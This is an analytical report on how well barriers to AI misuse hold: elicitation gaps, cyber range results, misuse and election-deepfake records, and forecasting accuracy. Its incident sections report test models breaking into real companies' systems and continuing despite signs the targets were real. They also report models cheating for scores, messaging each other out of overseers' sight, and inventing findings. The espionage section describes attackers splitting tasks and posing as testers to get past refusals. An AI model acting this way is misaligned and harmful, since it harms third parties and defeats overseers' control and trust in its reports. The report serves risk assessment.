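The easiest way to improve a model's performance is to reword the prompt. Testers can also give it tools, such as software that runs code or summarizes its earlier work so it can keep track of a long task. They can fine-tune it on examples, let it try again after failing, or give it more computing time for each attempt. They usually measure computing time in tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes.

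Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, reviewed methods like these and found that most of them improved performance as much as using more than five times the training compute would have. For some methods the figure was more than twenty times, although fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. The review included no new experiments and the models it covered are now very old, so the numbers don't apply to current systems. It still gave testers good reason to doubt that a model's score at release was the best it would ever get.

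Attackers differ in which of these methods they can use. Anyone can reword a prompt, but fine-tuning a model without the developer's knowledge requires a copy of its weights, and long runs cost money. Weak elicitation therefore understates what a state could do with a model more than what a novice could do. But the novice's disadvantage may be shrinking. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* notes that some non-technical users may still find installing a coding agent daunting, but that chatbots can help them do it.

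Models may also underperform deliberately, in which case more attempts and more computing time may not reveal what they can do.

### Repeated attempts

If a model succeeds with probability p on each of k independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 2% of independent attempts has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. A tester who makes only ten attempts has an 82% chance of seeing no success, and may well report that the model can't do the task. Ten failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 26%, since a model with that rate would fail all ten attempts about 5% of the time.

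An attacker may be able to afford many more attempts than the tester made. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so 100 attempts would cost about $1,000. The security firm Irregular, which worked with AISI on these tests, proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. A task that costs $10 per attempt and succeeds 2% of the time costs $500 per success, so a barrier that stops 98% of attempts can still be cheap to get past.

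All this assumes the attempts are independent. In each row of the table below, the first attempt on a target has a 2% chance of success.

| What happens over repeated attempts on one target | Chance of at least one success in 100 |
|---|---|
| Each attempt has an independent 2% chance | 87% |
| There is a 50% chance that the target is unbreakable; otherwise each attempt has a 4% chance | 49% |
| There is a 2% chance that the target always falls; otherwise it never does | 2% |
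| Each attempt has a 2% chance, but each failure has a 10% chance of getting the attacker shut out for good | 17% |

An average score over many tasks can't distinguish the first three cases. Testers have to repeat the same task many times to find out whether the model is unreliable at it or can't do it. The last row represents a monitored network. One attempt can also build on another, which makes the formula's answer too low. RAND observed one AI model building on the progress a different model had already made in the same system, which saved time and money.

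Repeated attempts help much less when nobody can tell which one worked. In a hacking exercise, the model either finds the hidden text or doesn't, so checking takes no effort. A novice with 100 protocols, two of them correct, would have to try them in the lab to find the correct ones. The formula therefore works fairly well for some cyberattacks but poorly for biology.

### Measured elicitation gaps

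The best recent measurements concern computing time. In work that AISI published with Irregular in March 2026, raising the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million let models solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and models released in November 2025 gained more than older ones. The samples were too small to give precise success rates. AISI and Irregular also couldn't say how much of the gain came from the models rather than the software around them, although a comparison of several models using the same kind of software suggested that the model matters.

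AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the gap as a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. When the budget rose from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, one recent model's horizon on cyber tasks rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the best models' horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. If a company had set its danger threshold at one working day, one of the best models would have been far below it on the small budget and well above it on the large one.

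The compute a model needs for a task grows with the time the task would take a person, so a fixed budget runs out on the longest tasks first. These are often the tasks that matter most for a threat model. For example, GPT-5.5 completed five of AISI's six longest exercises every time within 2.5 million tokens. When AISI removed the limit, the model completed the sixth every time too.

AISI chose the low token limit so that it could compare models released at different times, and said openly that this understated what they could do. That is a sensible way to measure a trend, but anyone who treats the resulting figure as the most a model can do is relying on a barrier that the testers imposed. The trend also depends on the limit, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than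 at 2.5 million. In February 2026, AISI had estimated that horizons at the lower limit doubled every 4.7 months. A trend 60% steeper would double them every 2.9 months.

More computing time helps on some tests but not others. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two sets of software tasks by about 25%, but on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest where a model can check its own work, for instance by running its code. Testers can learn more from a failure by checking whether the score was still rising when the budget ran out. If it was, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. If it levelled off long before, more computing time probably wouldn't have helped, though better tools or fine-tuning might.

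### How long the cyber barriers lasted

AISI wrote in April 2026 that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. No model completed any expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

Those exercises test one skill at a time, while a real attack may require dozens of steps in the right order. Until late 2025, completing such a sequence looked like a much stronger barrier. Many models quickly stopped benefiting from extra tokens because they lost track of their work, couldn't recover from errors and planned badly over long periods. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which tests models on complete attack scenarios, found a similar weakness. Models commonly did well at individual tasks but failed when they had to put them in sequence or fix problems they had caused. AISI and Irregular saw this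 weakness starting to lessen in the models of November 2025.

Five months later, Claude Mythos Preview overcame the barrier on AISI's first range, becoming the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. The range simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The newer version that also completed Cooling Tower finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, but with so few attempts the improvement could easily be chance.

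A test with many steps can make steady progress look sudden if evaluators count only completed attacks. A model that gets through each of 32 steps 90% of the time, independently, completes the whole attack about 3% of the time. At 98% per step, it does so 52% of the time. AISI also counts the steps, which gives more warning. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in April, averaged 16 but never completed the attack.

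AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Experts reviewed the network's security, and AISI did not deliberately include a way to break in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

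Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 11 attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 of 12. Even allowing for luck, both models' true success rates on this range are very probably above 75%. The median cost of a success fell by about 60%, from $429 for GPT-6 Astra to $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Barrier | When it still held | When it fell | Time between |
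|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level single exercises | Before April 2025 | 73% success in April 2026 | About a year to reach that rate |
| The Last Ones | GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and its successors failed | 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026 | Nearly two years |
| Cooling Tower | April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts in May 2026 | About a month |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed | All completed runs, reported in December 2026 | Five months at most |

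The times in the table run between model releases and published results, so they only roughly show how long each barrier lasted. Some models may also have failed because the tests didn't elicit their full capability. AISI gave GPT-4o at most 10 million tokens on The Last Ones, and no model has finished that range with a budget below 30 million. GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or a different prompt, in which case the barrier was already weaker in July than the result suggests.

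The designers of Zero Energy also overestimated how hard it would be for models to solve. They had spent five months building and securing the range, and Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected it to hold "for a lot longer". Models solved it the first time AISI used it. This is a clear case of overreliance by people who had been measuring AI progress in hacking since 2023.

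Ordinary test limits could have hidden the result. *AgentCyberRange*, a benchmark from June 2026, limits each task to two hours and to 150 or 500 steps, depending on the type of task. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a two-hour limit would have turned all 12 of its successes into failures.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a similar jump on different tests. The average success rate on CyScenarioBench rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. On FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware, success on the challenges that Irregular rates as hard rose from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite", so at least one barrier remained. The "Elite" rating may not be a good guide to how long that barrier will last. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges (17%) than on the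 easy ones (14%), which suggests that Irregular's ratings don't closely match what is difficult for a model.

### What the Zero Energy test removed and added

Poor elicitation makes a model look less dangerous than it is. A test can also make it look more dangerous by removing barriers that a real attacker would face. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but several other conditions differed from those of a real attack.

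| Condition in the test | Effect on the model's chances | Attackers for whom the difference matters most |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | Better than in public use | People who have only the public version |
| No security team was watching | Better than against a staffed network | Spies and others who need one particular, well-defended target |
| A setup error gave extra access to internal systems at the start | Better than from outside | Outsiders, more than insiders or people who already have a foothold |
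| The model had no internet access | Probably worse | Nearly all, since real attackers are online |
| The network was small, with no cloud systems or real users | Unclear: fewer ways in, but less to search | Those who attack large organisations |

Testers are right to turn safeguards off when they want to know what a model can do. The results are a reasonable guide to what someone who stole the weights could do, but a poor guide to what a customer, who faces the safeguards, could do. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter restrictions on high-risk cyber help and extra vetting for people who want broader access.

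Many attackers use other tools. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported in November that the NCSC attributes falling costs for attackers largely to hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers of access. Attackers who run open models avoid OpenAI's safeguards, but they also don't have GPT-6.2 Astra, so the Zero Energy result overstates what they can do until open models catch up. AISI found in 2025 that open models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier. It later found a smaller gap, but warned that the gap might not stay small after the jump that began with Mythos Preview. For these attackers, the main barrier is the delay before a comparable open model appears, which a developer can't lengthen by improving its own filters.

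The models had no login credentials, but AISI says they effectively started with the access of an intruder who already had a foothold. The result is therefore strong evidence about what they can do once inside this kind of network, but much weaker evidence about whether they can get in. AISI plans to test these two stages separately in the next version. Disconnecting the range from the internet removed help that a real attacker would have, but it was a sensible precaution because models have entered real companies' systems during tests.

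AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is right about the models' abilities, because a better setup could only reveal more of them. But real attacks might succeed less often than the test attacks did, because a real network might have people defending it. Someone who used the 12 successes out of 12 as the chance of a successful attack in a threat model would neglect those defenders.

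The difference also matters for OpenAI's "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity. A model can meet it by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI put both GPT-6.2 models in this category in November 2026, and AISI considers its own test results consistent with that classification. They are consistent if "hardened" describes only how the network was built and configured, but the word could also imply that somebody responds to an intrusion, which Zero Energy didn't test.

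### Tests with defenders present

Evaluators have long known about this gap. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, February 2025) listed the poor representation of defensive monitoring among the weaknesses of traditional hacking exercises. The Last Ones also had no active defenders or defensive tools, and it did not penalize models for setting off alerts. In April 2026, AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to incidents. By December, its hardest range had better security controls but still had no one responding to incidents. RAND also calls for tests with active defenders.

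Some tests have included automated defenders. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* describes experiments, run with the University of Naples Federico II and a simulation company, in which an AI defender changed a network's settings while an AI attacker tried to get through it. The attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the setup, though a 55% success rate would still be bad for a hospital or a power company. This is some evidence that an active defence can be a strong barrier, but Alias Robotics promotes automated defence, and the range is too wide to support a single estimate for a threat model.

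Defenders provide less protection against an attacker who doesn't care which network he gets into. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, the model never makes a mistake, and a security team has a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each step. The attack then succeeds 0.95^32, or 19%, of the time. A spy who needs one particular company's files will probably fail, and a failed attempt may alert the company. A criminal who will rob any company can try ten similar ones and has an 88% chance of getting into at least one, if the attempts are independent. At $168 an attempt, that costs him $1,680. He can also look for companies with no security team, which resemble AISI's test in having no defenders.

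## What observed misuse, incidents and non-events show

A capability test can't show how many people will try to misuse a model or what will get in their way. Records of actual use are better evidence of both. They show that people have greatly overestimated some harms and trusted some barriers that had already failed.

### GPT-2 and the 2024 elections

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, holding back the most capable versions at first largely because it feared that people would use them to produce misinformation. Similar warnings came before the 2020 American election, and again when Meta released a much more powerful model, LLaMA, in 2023. The Princeton researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* that they have seen no evidence of large-scale voter persuasion with LLaMA or any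 other language model.

LLaMA is the better test because GPT-2's staged release may itself have limited misuse. But it's hard to tell whether a model wrote a piece of text, and if so which one, so some misuse of both could have gone unnoticed.

Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos made with AI, are easier to count. Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 uses of AI that the magazine WIRED had recorded in elections around the world in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. One candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. Of the other 39, four were financial scams and 35 were deceptive political content. The researchers estimated that making similar content without AI would have cost at most a few hundred dollars in each deceptive case. In other counts, "cheap fakes", made with ordinary editing or actors,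 were seven times as common as AI content in the American election and over 20 times as common as deepfakes in Bangladesh.

In the best-known case, a phone call used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. The man who made the recording said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact. If a human impersonator would have charged $200, AI cut the cost of the recording by 99.5%. Nobody repeated the call, though, so the cost of making fakes was evidently not the main obstacle.

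Researchers disagree about what has limited the deceptive use of AI in politics. Kapoor and Narayanan credit limited demand and the cost of distribution, which Kapoor and his co-authors had also raised in their review of open models. People mostly accept false stories that fit what they already believe, so additional fakes compete for the attention of the same partisans. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) emphasises legal and reputational consequences, which led influencers and political consultants to make their use of AI obvious or promotional. It also found that social context limits which content spreads. How long the barrier lasts depends on which explanation is right. The consultant behind the fake Biden robocall faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. Such penalties would deter most consultants but not a foreign intelligence service, whereas a lack of demand would limit both.

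These counts are reasonable evidence that the warnings about 2024 gave the barriers too little weight, but they have some weaknesses. Kapoor and Narayanan had publicly predicted that AI would not cause a flood of misinformation, and they judged intent and cost themselves. WIRED could only record uses that somebody had noticed. Even a few deepfakes can do damage, and one researcher told PolitiFact that deepfakes had seemed quite effective at stirring up hostility between parties.

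The counts also don't cover the elections of 2025 and 2026, by which time the technology had changed. The fake Biden call played a fixed recording, but in April 2026 a company behind a network of fraudulent dating apps used Claude to hold conversations as more than 4,700 fictional people, reaching at least 25,000 real users in two weeks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the case and puts the total at about 2.36 million messages. Political persuasion by this method would not depend on a post going viral. But the company still had to find users, and it hired real people for live video calls because Claude couldn't make them.

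### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

The cyber espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is the clearest early case of assumed barriers failing against a real attacker. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Human operators chose the targets. Their software divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and the operators told Claude they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work and approving the next stage.

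This got the attackers past the model's refusals and greatly reduced their need for skilled staff. Other barriers partly held. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions, and its monitoring eventually detected the campaign. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

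If "a handful" means five, the success rate was about 17%. That would be a poor result for a team that had spent months on each target, but a good one for a few people attacking 30 organisations at once. The case doesn't measure uplift, because a state-sponsored group could probably have broken into some of these organisations without AI. Also, Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude.

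In its 2025 account, Anthropic called the invented results an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. By September 2026, it reported that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including individuals. Criminals it linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group used AI agents for nearly all of the work of taking more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. A Russian espionage group had agents check whether security products recognised its malware and rebuild it until it went undetected. These cases show that a shortage of skilled staff no longer stops some attackers, but not how common such attacks are, because Anthropic chose them for being notable.

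### Tests that reached the real internet

Turning off a model's cyber safeguards for a test is safe only if the model can't reach real systems. In 2026, models from several companies did reach them.

| Model | How it got online | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | Configuration error | Broke into third parties' systems | Attacked after failing to abort its task |
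| Claude Opus 4.7 | Configuration error | Took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of company data | Continued, assuming the company was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Configuration error | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems | Decided they were simulated |
| Anthropic research model | Configuration error | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually stopped |
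| Google's Gemini | Configuration error | Entered three companies' systems | Stopped |
| OpenAI research models | Exploited flaws in OpenAI's own systems | Ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face and took limited private data | Some noted that the attack was probably unauthorised, but continued |

Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed within two months. In July 2026, its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, so it assumed the real systems it found were part of the exercise. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic because the newest of the three models had stopped once it realised its target was real.

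In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. It now blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. When its researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked anyway, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The newest model kept attacking in most of its reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck, and Anthropic had been too quick in July to treat a single good outcome as a sign of a new barrier.

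According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the machines used to test its models had no direct internet access, but the models could install software through an internal server that did. By late May, models in training had found a way to send internet requests through this server and were leaving each other messages on it. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this at the time. But the leaders who dealt with an outage of the server in July didn't know how significant the team's observations were, so they had the server rebuilt and let the tests resume. Agents were back online by 8 July and running code at Hugging Face by 11 July. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

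OpenAI attributes the behaviour to cheating for higher scores, persistence at seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting each other's goals. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. Many of the agents had already found the answer they needed but kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed that OpenAI's grading software would also check how they had got it.

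The incidents at different companies are not independent. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Irregular was running the test in which Gemini broke into the three companies. A spokesperson said that the same security issues had led to similar incidents with other companies' models. Irregular had also built the tests in Anthropic's four cases. Anyone who counted each company's isolation as a separate barrier was therefore counting the same contractor's work several times. Meta has also disclosed that its models broke into real systems during testing. An incident at AISI was different because the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains.

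Anthropic found that the cyber filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it disclosed in July. The failures were also rare, as Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a company that does 100,000 runs a year should expect about four harmful runs.

### Five worrying biology cases

In September 2026, Anthropic published five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. It said it knew of no private company that had published such evidence before.

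The first case involved a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. In May 2026, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator returned within days and began using other companies' more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse.

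In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's newer models confined the researcher to some of its weakest models, which mostly provided clerical help. In the third case, a customer had Claude Opus 5 draft a grant application in about an hour. The application concerned how the family of viruses that includes smallpox evades the immune system, and the filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. The last two cases concerned the design of venoms and toxins, largely for stated medical purposes. In one, the researcher told Claude to keep the identity of the toxins vague in official progress reports.

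Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* overstates the evidence when it describes the models as "being used to develop biological weapons". Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm, and research that could make a virus more dangerous can also help people design a vaccine.

The scientists' efforts to hide are weaker evidence of bad intent than they seem, because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in their countries and anyone there has to hide to use it. Suppose 10,000 scientists in such countries want to use Claude and 10 of them work on weapons. If all 10 conceal who they are, and so do 5,000 of the others, weapons scientists make up 0.2% of those hiding (10 of 5,010), compared with 0.1% of the whole group. Vague progress reports are more suspicious, but they could reflect ordinary secrecy in a state programme.

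An innocent explanation from the scientist wouldn't settle the question either, because any harmful intent may belong to someone who never uses the model. Anthropic points out that the Soviet Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work.

The cases show more about barriers than about motives. Bans delayed one operator by only a few days, and one company's refusal protects little if a competitor's model will answer, but the filters reduced the help available to the bird flu researcher. The cases provide little evidence about novices, since the people involved were working scientists, some of whom had access to specialised laboratories.

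### How little a non-event proves

People often cite the absence of a disaster as evidence that the barriers are strong. How much it shows depends on how long they have been watching. If events occur independently at a constant rate of λ per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is

P(no events) = e^(−λT)

The 95% upper bound is the rate λ at which the chance of seeing no attack in T years falls to 5%. This happens when λT is about 3, so the bound is about 3/T. Three years without an attack therefore rule out only rates above about one a year, at 95% confidence. The true rate could be far lower, but showing that requires other evidence.

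A few years without a rare catastrophe provide almost no evidence about how likely it is. Righetti estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic from a small group's attack is 0.15% today and 1.0% with more capable AI. The chance of three years without such an epidemic is 99.6% at the first rate and 97.0% at the second, so three years without one can hardly distinguish the two. Ruling out a rate of 1% a year would take about 300 years without such an epidemic.

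The formula also assumes that the rate is constant and that observers notice every event. Under those assumptions, three years with no observed events give an upper bound of one event a year. If AI progress doubles the rate each year, the upper bound on the current rate is about 1.7 a year. If the rate is constant but observers notice only a quarter of the events, the bound is four a year.

Detection of AI incidents is poor. In the cases disclosed in July 2026, Claude broke into three organisations. Anthropic managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed. Anthropic's first search also missed a fourth incident, from January, which the company found only in August. At the start of July, public reports included no such incidents, although models from at least two companies had already broken into real systems.

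Even a complete record of harm doesn't show which barrier prevented it.

| Why no harm occurred | What else investigators should find | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards stopped it | Many blocked attempts | A way round the safeguards, or an equally capable open model |
| Few people wanted to cause it | Few attempts, even with unprotected models | A new group with a motive |
| Nobody noticed it | More cases when someone searches harder | Better monitoring |

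Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none of the misuse cases in Anthropic's September report involved the company's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Safeguards are one plausible reason, since Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. But Fable 5 came out in June and the report covers activity only up to August, so there were at most three months to observe. Finding no cases in so short a period only puts an upper bound of 12 a year on the rate. Mythos wasn't available to the general public at all. Criminals may also have found the older models good enough, or hidden their activity better.

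Election deepfakes provide stronger evidence about the barriers than a period with no known attempts, because researchers could examine dozens of attempts and see that most achieved little.

### Slow institutions and fast attackers

One general explanation for missing harms is that society takes a long time to put new technology to use. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which they class as normal technologies even though both transformed society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argued that human and organisational change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than progress in capabilities will, though they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials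 will still take years unless somebody reforms them.

An attacker doesn't need any institution to change, whereas a hospital that wants to use AI has to train staff, protect patients' data and satisfy regulators. One of the attackers in Anthropic's report, a politically motivated hacker using stolen access keys, ran a campaign against several victims that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Slow institutions can even make such attacks worse. If criminals adopt a new model within a month and companies take a year to improve their defences, the criminals have an 11-month advantage.

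This is a good objection to anyone who thinks slow adoption protects against misuse, but Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan don't draw that conclusion. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available and call society's resilience the most neglected defence.

Attackers also face bottlenecks, especially when they need to build something. A group in northern Yemen used several instances of Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests, and the group test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and the group asked Claude why within hours.

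## What forecasting records show

Forecasters have usually underestimated what AI models would be able to do. In the best test so far of how much models help people in practice, forecasters overestimated the help. If both results hold more widely, people give too much weight to barriers to a capability and neglect barriers to using it. Both results have exceptions, and the evidence for each is weaker than the number of published forecasts suggests.

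### Forecasts of capability

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts 172 questions about threats to humanity in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By September 2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Four of the 38 questions were about AI. Three concerned the best scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts), and the fourth concerned a gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

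| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Four unlikely outcomes in the same direction need an explanation, even though one alone wouldn't show that a forecaster was wrong. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be about 0.003% by the superforecasters' figures and 0.2% by the experts'. But they weren't independent, because the same improvements in language models raised all four results. In the extreme case, where the least likely outcome never happens without the other three, the chance of all four equals the chance of that one outcome. That is 2.3% for the superforecasters, which is still a bad result, and 8.6% for the experts, which is much weaker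 evidence of a mistake.

Later forecasts also predicted slower progress than occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes a panel of over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters that the institute has surveyed regularly since 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the panel, compared some of the panel's forecasts with events. He had predicted a best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but the best score was 94% by September 2026.

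In late 2025 the panel's median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems and that earlier models had together solved three of them, so GPT-5.2's five correct answers were a smaller advance than they seem when given as a percentage. But the experts were forecasting the score, and by Todd's count the best score at the end of 2025 was 53%.

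The panel also predicted the 80% time horizon that METR measures on software tasks. The best horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Todd had predicted 6 hours, and in October he thought that was on track.

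The biggest misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a white paper, reports that the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Success that early wouldn't refute the 60% forecast, but it would count against it somewhat, because a 60% chance spread at a constant rate over 15 years implies only about a 6% chance of success in the first year.

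Todd gives two reasons for his own mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often put his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully understood that when scores grow exponentially, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. On that kind of trend, models that all score 2% on a test are only a few doublings from a high score, even though the test looks like a strong barrier.

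One group that did better was the 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, who answered a survey at the start of 2025 about the year ahead. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. If fear of AI makes people exaggerate its abilities, this group should have overestimated its progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results.

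| Test | Best score at the start | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software fixes) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters were too high on one test, too low on two and almost exactly right on the other two. Their worst miss was on hacking, where they were 20 points too low. Some had reasoned that AI companies wouldn't want to report high scores on a test of cyberattack skills, but this barrier to publication turned out to be weak.

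Scoring every question together can hide a bias. Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts of AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus in 2019. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Javier Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers. The forecasts showed no overall bias, but when he separated the questions by type, he found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated both computing power and the number of research papers. The overestimates are weak evidence about practical effects. The computing questions, for example, were partly about supercomputers used mostly for other work.

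### Predictions of the laboratory trial

Forecasts of practical help are much rarer. The best example concerns the Active Site trial, in which AI made no significant difference to whether novices completed the core laboratory tasks. Before anyone outside the trial knew the result, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median predictions.

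| Forecasters | Success with the internet only | Success with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 30 biosecurity experts | Between 8% and 30% | Between 16% and 40% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters predicted 27%, and their medians imply that AI would multiply a novice's chance of success by 2.25. If they had applied that multiplier to the true success rate without AI, 6.6%, they would have predicted about 15%. So roughly 12 points of the 22-point error came from underestimating how hard the work is, and 10 points came from overestimating how much AI would help.

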